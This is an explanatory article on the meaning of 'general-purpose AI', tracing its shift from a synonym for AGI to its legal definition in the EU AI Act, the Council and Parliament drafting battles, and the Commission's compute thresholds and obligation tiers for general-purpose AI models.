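# "General-purpose AI": how the term is defined and how it differs from "frontier AI" and "foundation model"

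## What the phrase means, and what it meant before

General-purpose AI (GPAI) is artificial intelligence that can perform a wide variety of tasks and was not built for one function. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one thing or a few very similar things. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a chatbot such as ChatGPT can translate a letter, write code, summarise a contract or draft a speech, even though its developers did not specify those tasks in advance.

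Two documents made the phrase official vocabulary. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with guidance from more than 100 independent experts. Its current edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), uses the phrase for "AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks". Other names are also in use. "Foundation model" means a model that others can adapt to many later tasks, and "frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adopts "general-purpose" as a useful label but says there is no clear consensus on what to call these systems.

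"A wide variety" is a looser test than it sounds. The Report's first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, among its examples of general-purpose models. AlphaFold 3 cannot hold a conversation. It qualifies because variety within one domain, such as structural biology, is enough, and a model need not handle text, images and speech together. Breadth is also a different thing from skill. The chess program has a great deal of skill and almost no breadth, while an AI that did a thousand things rather badly would still fit the Report's one-sentence definition. (The Act is stricter here, and asks for competence as well as range.)

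### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Both the Act and the Report distinguish an AI model from an AI system. The model is what training produces, and the interim edition compares it to an engine. The system is the finished product built around the model. One model can be used in several products. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, two systems that both ran on GPT-4 in the summer of 2024.

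The line between model and system is less clear than the engine comparison suggests. Hermanns and colleagues point out that the Act never defines "AI model" on its own. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed regulations, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of its architecture (the layout of the calculations) and its trained parameters (the numbers used in them). Everything else, such as the interface that takes in a user's words and returns an answer, belongs to the system. Where the line falls can decide who is held responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of the chat app AlienChat of producing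 obscene material, and held them at fault because parts of their system, rather than the underlying model, had elicited it.

Developers train these models rather than programming them in the ordinary sense. For example, a model might receive the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and predict the 501st, and the training process then adjusts its parameters according to how wrong the prediction was. During pre-training, the model repeats this over huge amounts of data, mostly from the internet, and acquires general background knowledge. Fine-tuning then refines how the model uses that knowledge, often with feedback from thousands of contracted workers. Much of the model's generality comes from learning before people find tasks for it.

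A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the interim edition, training Google's language model PaLM took 6,144 chips 50 days, equivalent to about 840 years on a single chip. The same edition estimated that training compute for leading models was growing roughly fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

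Under the Act, a provider is the person or organisation that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and Microsoft is the provider of Copilot. A system's intended purpose is the use for which its provider supplies it, and the Act's original risk classes depend on that purpose. If a firm sells software for sorting job applications, a regulator can judge how risky that use is. A chatbot's purpose is harder to state briefly, because the chatbot will also sort job applications if a manager asks it to, whatever its provider intended.

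The same product can fall into different categories depending on the definition used. Suppose a firm builds its application sorter on top of GPT-4 and sells it for that use only. Hermanns and colleagues read the Act as treating the result as an ordinary AI system that contains a general-purpose model. Under the interim edition's definition, the sorter is itself general-purpose AI, because the definition covers any system built on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one.

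### When "general-purpose" meant "human-level"

Computer scientists once used "general-purpose AI" to mean a machine with the range of a human mind, which most people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), the concept of a general-purpose AI system was rare before the EU began work on the Act. The few earlier uses mostly had this far more ambitious meaning.

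In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wrote that real human-level AI would imply automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. Nilsson argued that to reach it, researchers should stop building special-purpose systems and develop "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of human jobs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rightly includes the passage in a collection of definitions of AGI.

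A small research community later adopted "general-purpose AI" as a label. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, required such a system to accomplish a wide range of tasks, including tasks that its designers had not foreseen. Their wording is very close to today's definitions, but their standard was much higher. They wanted a system that keeps learning and adapting in new situations, and they wrote that nobody had yet built the kind of generality that novel situations demand. They also used "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without distinguishing between them. A year later, Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, put the two terms together in the phrase "general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI)". *I-athlon*, a 2016 article in AI Magazine, proposed measuring progress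 in "general-purpose AI" with a series of events that would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used the phrase the same way. In a getAbstract interview titled *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Wiederstein (2019) asked him to imagine that human-level AI was within reach and to name the advantages and drawbacks. Russell began his reply with what people would get from "general-purpose AI", treating the two terms as equivalent, as they were in 2019.

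The current meaning of "general-purpose AI" no longer involves a comparison with people. AGI has no agreed definition, but most versions compare a machine with humans. One from 1997 asks for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's asks for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An exception, described in press reports in December 2024, is an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives when OpenAI has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Whether a model is general-purpose in the Report's sense depends on how many different kinds of task it can do, with no need to compare it with a human. The interim edition therefore calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than AGI. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), again warns against confusing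 the two and adds that several existing models already meet the criteria for general-purpose AI.

An AGI would also be general-purpose AI, but general-purpose AI need not be anywhere near AGI. The word "general" describes the purpose in "general-purpose AI" and the intelligence in "artificial general intelligence".

People still confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. In late 2021, the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate legislation, circulated a draft that mentioned "general purpose AI systems" and gave examples such as image recognition and translation. Some readers interested in AGI welcomed the draft as the first attempt by an important government to regulate general AI.

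In the legal paper *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Calderonio (2023) puts the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI system under the heading "Artificial general intelligence" and then uses "AGI" for the legal category. That definition covers any system that its provider intends for generally applicable functions such as speech recognition or pattern detection, and such products had been on sale for years. Yet within a couple of pages, Calderonio also treats AGI as speculative and expects it to "see the light in the near future". These two uses of "AGI" are consistent only if the term has a different meaning in each.

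Journalists have done the same. CNN (2023) introduced an interview with Russell by asking whether general-purpose AI, which it explained as "AI that is as capable as humans", would eventually take over the world. That explanation matches how Russell had used the phrase in 2019. A February 2026 news story about the Report itself, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, explains general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence". This mistake is harder to excuse, although the English text is a machine-assisted translation from German, which may be part of the problem. The story also mentions that these systems can fail at counting objects, an ordinary weakness in general-purpose AI that would be strange in a general intelligence.

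The Act and the Report both deal with products that hundreds of millions of people use every week. Anyone who takes "general-purpose AI" to mean AGI will wrongly conclude that the Act regulates a hypothetical machine and that the Report is a forecast.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists have a similar phrase, "general purpose technology", with a separate history. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), used it for the few technologies that drive growth across an economy, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. They described three features of these technologies: pervasive use across many sectors, room for continued technical improvement, and "innovational complementarities". The last means that progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it, and those industries'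 inventions in turn make the technology more worth improving. Factories, for instance, got the most out of electric motors once engineers had redesigned the factory floor around them.

The economists' test applies to a technology as a whole, over decades, and doesn't require any single device to be versatile. The motor in a sewing machine, for example, only drives that machine. AI could meet the test in the same way, through thousands of narrow systems that each do one job. The interim edition notes that narrow AI already works inside a vast range of products in fields like medicine, advertising and banking. Conversely, a model that can write, translate and code would be general-purpose AI even if the laboratory that trained it never used or released it, and so had no effect on the economy.

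The two ideas meet in large language models. In the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title plays on a shared abbreviation, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues asked whether generative pre-trained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies. They went through the tasks that make up American occupations and rated whether access to a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. With the model alone, about 15% of all tasks could be done significantly faster; with additional software built on such models, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. This gap suggests that much of the benefit depends on other people's inventions, which is consistent with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third feature. However, these are estimates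 of what could happen, and pervasiveness depends on what firms actually do. The versatility of a single model is a reason to expect the technology to spread, but it does not show that the two phrases mean the same thing.

### The other GPAI

GPAI also stands for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international body that promotes responsible AI. This GPAI is pronounced "Gee-Pay", according to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal. The partnership dates from June 2020, before the EU had published any draft of the Act. According to *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a page on the partnership's website, it had fifteen founding members, including the EU.

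In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The new arrangement included 44 countries at the start (OECD, 2024) and now includes 46, not counting the EU. The merged body kept the old name, so the clash remained. The partnership's page also uses the phrase in the economists' sense, describing AI as "a general-purpose digital technology" that cuts across sectors.

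Official texts mostly avoid the ambiguity by writing the phrase out, as the Act does with "general-purpose AI model" in its definition and the Report does with "general-purpose AI". *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a guest post on the OECD website that also hosts the partnership, uses "GPAIS", with the S for "systems". Lawyers and programmers are less careful. Hermanns and colleagues write "GPAI model" throughout, as does much of the commentary on the Act. The word after the abbreviation is then usually the best clue to whether it means the technology, as in "GPAI model", or the partnership, as in "GPAI member", which refers to a country.

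## How the term entered the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, would have had to manage the risks, document how the software worked and check the quality of the training data before selling it. Providers of software for harmless purposes would have had few duties or none. A language model with many uses had no single purpose to sort it by.

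The draft addressed many-purpose systems indirectly. According to Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a policy brief from the non-profit behind Firefox, any firm that adapted such a system to a high-risk use would take on all the duties of a provider. The company that had built the system would largely escape those duties, though it was often far larger and the only one with access to the original training data.

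The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and the Council introduced the term "general purpose AI". National governments take six-month turns chairing the Council. Between November 2021 and September 2022, the Slovenian, French and Czech chairs (the "Presidencies") each changed the proposed obligations for builders of general purpose AI systems.

### Three drafts in the Council

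The term "general-purpose AI" entered the drafting of the EU AI Act as an exemption, in Slovenia's proposed Article 52a. Under that article, selling a general-purpose system did not by itself trigger any duties. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one, legally became the provider. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), dated 22 November, explained Slovenia's concern that if someone else built a general-purpose system into another product, the original provider might have little or no influence over whether that product obeyed the law. An explanatory paragraph, which the digital-policy group Open Future reproduced in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), justified the exemption on the grounds that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

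France reversed this on 13 May 2022. In the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), the French Presidency replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If a general-purpose system "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, the new articles required its provider to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy and cybersecurity. They did not require human oversight, which makes sense because oversight depends on where a customer installs the system. The provider could certify its own compliance without an outside inspector, but had to keep the paperwork for ten years and give other firms the information they needed to comply. Because general-purpose systems lacked an intended purpose, providers were to read any mention of one in these requirements as "possible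 use" as a high-risk system.

Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded every high-risk use, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A separate clause exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether.

The Czech Presidency kept the principle that builders of general-purpose systems should have duties, but postponed deciding what those duties would require in practice. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September, no longer applied the high-risk requirements directly to these systems. The Commission would first have to study the requirements' impact and then adopt an implementing act (detailed rules made under a law already in force) specifying how they should apply, taking account of technical feasibility. The text kept both exemptions and added a safeguard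 against large companies using small partner firms to avoid the duties. The governments adopted their common position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and Open Future noted that the general-purpose provisions had not changed since September.

### The campaigns for and against

Supporters of inclusion argued mainly that responsibility should fall on those able to fix a problem. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, pointed out in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) that several hundred applications can be built on a single language system, so one flaw reaches all of them. Its example was GPT-3, in which researchers had found a bias against Muslims. A small firm that builds a product on GPT-3 did not introduce the bias and can do little to remove it. The institute proposed stricter articles than France's, with an outside assessor in place of self-certification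 and a duty to assess foreseeable misuse. It wanted the law to treat both the original developer and the firm adapting the system as providers where both had shaped the product.

Mozilla's brief has the best worked example of why neither company can carry the whole burden. Company A wants short summaries of applicants' writing samples and fine-tunes a language model that it rents from company B. A cannot document B's training data, which it has never seen and which may be a trade secret. B cannot test the model for recruitment, because it doesn't know that A is recruiting with it, and it has no access to the data that A used for fine-tuning. Mozilla's solution was to divide the duties: B handles the design, the risks it can foresee and the formal assessment, while A tests the system in near-real conditions and supervises its use. (Mozilla also wanted a lighter regime for open-source models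 released non-commercially, provided that their developers published the information others needed to comply.)

The opt-out in Article 4c drew the sharpest criticism. A company could shed its responsibilities with a line in the instructions, and Mozilla feared that the largest companies would do so. In *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, co-signed by more than 50 institutions and individuals, the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, made the same objection to what it called "a standard legal disclaimer". It also argued that some harms come from the choice of data and design, and that nobody can repair these properly in the finished application.

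Ten trade associations led by the software lobby BSA (2022) urged the EU to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI in the Act. They did so on 27 September 2022, four days after the Czech draft and two days before the governments' experts were due to discuss it. The associations argued that including these systems would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, damage open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe.

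The objection about risk is strong against the French draft. Almost any versatile system may be used for something high-risk, so "possible use" comes close to regulating versatility itself. The objection about impossibility is weaker than it looks, because Mozilla accepted its premise that a model's builder cannot test for unknown uses. Industry concluded that the builder should have no such duties, while Mozilla concluded that the builder should have the duties it can perform. Mozilla's conclusion follows more naturally, since a company's inability to test for every use does not excuse it from documenting its own training data.

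Each camp also claimed to be protecting small businesses. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI whose analysis the Future of Life Institute relied on, warned that excluding general-purpose AI from the Act would leave start-ups to make other companies' systems comply with the law, which they might not be able to do.

### "Generally applicable functions"

From the French draft onwards, the Council defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider means to carry out "generally applicable functions". The examples in the definition included translation, question answering, pattern detection and the recognition of speech or images. The Council added that such a system might be used in many contexts and built into many other systems.

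Each of these examples, however, can be a narrow product. A speech recogniser does one thing, but hospitals, banks and call centres can all use it. The wording therefore covered software that people could use in many places, even if it did only one thing. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* warns that the wording might even cover linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data. France also changed Slovenia's "able to perform" to "intended by the provider". Oddly, this made the provider's intentions part of the definition, when these systems had caused trouble because they had no intended purpose.

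Several critics offered replacements. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) defined a general-purpose system as one that can handle, or be adapted to handle, various separate tasks, including some that its developers never deliberately trained it for. This definition excludes a system that only recognises speech. It also distinguishes a versatile system from a package of single-purpose programs, as *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* explains. Mozilla proposed defining these systems by their lack of a specific intended purpose.

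Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, preferred to define general-purpose AI as any system scoring above x percent on an official EU test of generality, with x left unspecified. Until such a test existed, he suggested counting any system that could foreseeably carry out a broad range of tasks (for example, ten or more) from an official EU list without substantial modification.

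No such list existed, and the result would have depended heavily on who wrote it. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* considers O\*NET, a database of occupations, as a possible basis. O\*NET lists about 19,500 tasks and 300 broader work activities. In the task list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. A program could therefore reach ten tasks without being versatile, and a developer hoping to stay under the threshold would have an incentive to argue that two of its ten tasks were the same.

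Some campaigners liked how broad the Council's definition was. AI Now called it "a good model", because a category restricted to chatbots would soon be out of date. Mozilla noted that it also covered the ready-made models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were renting out through their cloud services, such as those for detecting objects in images. This suited anyone who wanted those companies to share responsibility.

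The definition also covered European start-ups. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the German AI initiative appliedAI and its partners surveyed 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six EU countries between mid-October and mid-November 2022. Of the 112 that answered the question, 45% considered their system to be general-purpose and another 13% were unsure. appliedAI concluded that legislators had written the rules with the large models of big technology companies in mind but had also covered many European start-ups.

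Although the figures are good evidence that the definition was hard to apply, they are a poor guide to how many firms it would have burdened. The companies classified themselves, and appliedAI acknowledged that it did not know how familiar they were with the Act. It also acknowledged that estimates of the number of AI start-ups in Europe ran as high as 1,600. Its claim that the 45% would be subject to the obligations of general-purpose providers overlooks the Council's exemption for small and medium-sized companies. Elsewhere in the survey, appliedAI responded that start-ups intend to grow and so must plan for compliance from the beginning. That is a fair point about long-run costs, but a 50-person company would still not be a regulated provider.

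### Parliament, Spain and the foundation model

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than a week before the governments adopted their position. The Council had by then been drafting rules on technology with many uses for a year, but ChatGPT's success made the work urgent and drew attention to the large models underneath products like it. Aspen Digital, in *Lineage Entries*, describes EU policymakers as "suddenly" having to fit this technology into a law designed for narrow uses, which is true of the public debate but not of the Council's drafting.

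Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and defined two terms where the Council had defined one. It defined a "foundation model", a term Stanford researchers had introduced in 2021, as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It defined a "general purpose AI system" as a system that could be used in and adapted to many applications for which it was not specifically designed, which is close to the definition proposed by Gutierrez and colleagues. Parliament attached the new duties to foundation models. These duties would apply before a model was built into a product, regardless of the product's risk category, and Parliament set them out in the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission.

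Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to settle a common text in negotiations known as trilogues, with Spain now chairing the Council. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note of 17 October, Spain accepted Parliament's object and proposed tiers:

- Providers of all foundation models would document and evaluate them, and give information to the companies building on them.
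- Providers of "very capable" foundation models would also have to let approved outsiders probe the models for weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, and undergo independent checks. Training compute would decide which models belonged here, at least provisionally.
- Providers of general-purpose AI systems in very wide use would face outside testing and risk management as well. Spain suggested 10,000 business users or 45 million end users as the threshold.

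France and Germany led the opposition to stricter rules for the strongest foundation models, which the press called "high-impact". They wanted the law to follow the level of risk posed by AI systems, not foundation models, as Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Italy joined them that November in a paper that argued the risk lies in how people apply the technology and proposed mandatory self-regulation of foundation models through codes of conduct. Industry had made a similar case in September, when around fifteen associations asked negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and spare the "building blocks", according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

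The disagreement was over whether a model can be dangerous before anyone has given it a use. France, Germany and Italy defended the approach of the 2021 draft, in which risk comes from purpose. Spain took the opposite view of the strongest models, arguing in its note that they might have capabilities nobody yet fully understood, and that these could endanger life or public health at large or help spread disinformation on a massive scale. If that is right, regulating each use only once it appears would be too late, and the firm that puts the model to use may be the least able to see the danger.

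On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but renamed the models they covered. Nine days later a version went to the governments' ambassadors in a second note from the Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It proposed rules for "general-purpose AI models" instead of foundation models, and the stated reason was that this made the approach "technology-neutral". As a concession to opponents of statutory rules, providers could show compliance by following codes of practice.

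*Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, the text before the negotiators on 6 December, set the compute threshold for the upper tier at 10^25 operations, down from 10^26, which brought more models into the tier. It omitted an earlier, separate trigger based on the number of business users. It required evaluation against standard protocols only for models in the upper tier, whereas the November draft had placed that duty on every provider. Its definition also included a new condition, that the model "displays significant generality". The three institutions reached a political agreement two days later.

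### The Council's name and Parliament's object

The table compares the successive definitions to test whether the Act kept the Council's term, "general-purpose AI", but used it to regulate what Parliament called foundation models. The last column follows the wording of the final Act as Sun and colleagues quote it.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish note, October 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
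| Name | Foundation model | Foundation model | General-purpose AI model |
| Training | On broad data at scale | No condition | Large-scale self-supervised training included, but not required |
| Generality | Designed for generality of output | No separate condition | Displays significant generality |
| Tasks | Adaptable to a wide range | Competently performs a wide range | Competently performs a wide range |

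The Council's 2022 position had no rules aimed at models as such, while the final Act has a whole chapter on them. The Spanish Council presidency's wording for a foundation model, one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks", reappears almost unchanged in November 2023 as the definition of a general-purpose AI model. In the text of 6 December 2023, a paragraph on copyright that otherwise speaks of general-purpose AI models still refers to the training of "these foundation models". According to *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, published by Tech Policy Press, the final category matches what AI researchers mean by a foundation model.

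Parliament's "foundation model" only loosely matches the final Act's "general-purpose AI model", because the definition changed along with the name. Parliament's definition depended on how developers had trained and designed the model and on whether others could adapt it, while the final one depends on what the model can do. A model that is useless until somebody fine-tunes it therefore fits Parliament's wording well but the final wording rather badly. A model that proved versatile despite being trained on narrow data would meet only the final definition. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024), who compared the three institutions' drafts, thought that general-purpose capabilities were the right basis for defining even a "foundation model", provided that they were measured by standardised evaluations, which the final definition does not include.

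The Council's term was "general purpose AI system", but most of the Act's duties for general-purpose AI now apply to "models", a word that came from Parliament. The Act also defines a general-purpose AI system. A company that changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. This rule is very close to what Slovenia proposed in November 2021, and resembles neither France's list of duties nor the Czech promise of a later list.

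## How the EU decides whether a model is general-purpose

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities but gives no way to measure them. The European Commission provided one on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (the Guidelines). The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on these models, and it bases that enforcement on the Guidelines.

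### The definition

Article 3(63) begins with training and gives the example of self-supervision on large amounts of data, the method behind next-word prediction. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

The definition mainly requires that the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These two requirements sound the same, and neither the article nor Recital 97 explains what the first adds to the second. Advertising a versatile model for a single use does not exempt it from the definition.

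Two further elements of the definition exclude very few models. Other firms must be able to build the model into a variety of products, which is true of almost any model they can access. The definition also applies whether the provider offers the model as a download, a physical copy or paid access over the internet.

The definition ends with an exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* adds that the Act's obligations apply once the provider places such a model on the market.

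### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision at scale on a large amount of data, "should be considered" to meet the core of the definition. Developers know their models' parameter counts, but the recital doesn't specify how much data counts as "a large amount". The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the April draft of the Guidelines, proposed a threshold for training compute instead. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can account for both.

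The final Guidelines put that threshold at 10^23 operations, which the European Commission considers typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. The usual approximation for language models is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so a billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the threshold from 10^22 in the April draft because several of its reference models below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, published shortly before the rules took effect, cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold, and possibly 126 more.

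The second part of the criterion is that the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text. This excludes a chess program, which could also use 10^23 operations. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other medium gives them such a wide range of capabilities. It concedes that image and video models typically do fewer things, but includes them because a model that can produce whatever images or video a user describes is useful for many tasks.

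The AI Office's April draft differed on this point. It counted any model that generated text or images as general-purpose, but would have required benchmark results to show the breadth of a model trained only on speech. The draft also gave a model trained only on computer code as an example of one that might be too narrow to qualify. The final version treats code as text and drops that example.

A model that meets the criterion does not count as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality, while an exceptionally versatile model counts even if it misses the criterion. The Guidelines exclude several hypothetical models that each used 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. Those built only to transcribe speech, read text aloud or generate songs can produce language, but each does too few things. Those built for chess, video games or weather forecasting also do too few things,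 and they fail the output requirement.

One of these examples conflicts with the final criterion, which requires images made from text. The Guidelines treat a tool that sharpens low-resolution pictures as meeting the criterion because it can "generate images". This reasoning is almost the same as in the April draft, under which any image generator counted, and the Commission seems not to have updated it. The tool is too narrow to qualify as general-purpose either way.

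### Compute against four other tests

Compute measures how much work went into training, so it is only an indirect measure of how many things a model can do. In 2023, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* assessed four tests that are more direct.

- *Number of tasks.* Besides the difficulty of deciding which tasks are distinct, somebody has to keep the list up to date. Existing lists also tend to favour one kind of model: BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tasks, is only for language models.
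- *Performance.* A primitive autocomplete could in theory write a complex report, but it would do so badly, so this test asks how well a system does each task. Regulators would have to choose the benchmarks and the pass marks, and developers might misrepresent their systems' abilities.
- *Adaptability.* A face recogniser can only recognise faces, whereas a general-purpose system can pick up a new task from a few examples or a description. The video game AI Dungeon restricted GPT-3 to fantasy role-play, but with the right prompts players could get it to do other things. The drawback is that some systems without a fixed purpose cannot adapt like this.
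- *Emergence.* Some abilities appear only once a model is large enough. Finding them is good evidence of generality, but nobody can reliably predict them, and their absence proves little.

The paper proposed that a system should count as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four, though it described them as best used together. Article 3(63) in effect adopted the first two, number of tasks and performance, by referring to models that can "competently" perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Guidelines measure both indirectly, using compute as a proxy for competence and the ability to produce language or pictures as a proxy for range.

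This approach is crude, but providers can apply it without waiting for an official benchmark. The April draft described benchmarks as "too immature" to classify models reliably, and the European Commission now says only that it may consider them in future. Many of the providers that must classify their own models are small firms, and a test that is easy to apply and allows exceptions for unusual cases serves them better than waiting for an accurate one.

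However, a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below 10^23 operations. The exception for versatile models below the threshold should cover them, but only if someone notices them.

### The upper tier

A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk is one with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the law presumes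 high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower line. (California's line is higher still, at 10^26.)

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification can be due before the model exists, because companies plan their compute in advance and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run.

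A provider can seek exemption from the upper tier by arguing, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the tier's duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards such as filters, however good, are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers that a model's dangerous abilities still pose a risk that needs continuous management.

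The most advanced models become more capable each year, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Until then, more and more unexceptional models will exceed the threshold, and their providers will have to notify the Commission and then explain why their models are less capable than the most advanced ones.

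The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the types of input and output a model handles. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one. The Commission can only designate general-purpose AI models, so it can't use this power on a dangerous model that isn't general-purpose.

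### What each tier owes

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies building on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the public summary, if they offer the model free of charge and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information.

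The open-source exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier. Their providers must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on from theft and attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting these duties, but does not affect which models count as general-purpose. Independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, signatories in the upper tier submit a safety and security framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission that its own way of meeting them is adequate.

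A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not become a provider. It becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then the European Commission requires it to document only the modification.

A product counts as a general-purpose AI system under Article 3(66) if it is built on a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Recital 100, as quoted by the law firm CMS, has the same condition. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject qualifies, but a tool that only sorts job applications does not, even if it runs on the same model. A company that trained its own general-purpose model and sells it only as part of such a tool still has a provider's duties for the model.

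### A hard case: the protein model ESM3

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models could help someone make a biological weapon and that the Act should cover them, but that the Guidelines leave them out. The paper judges that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

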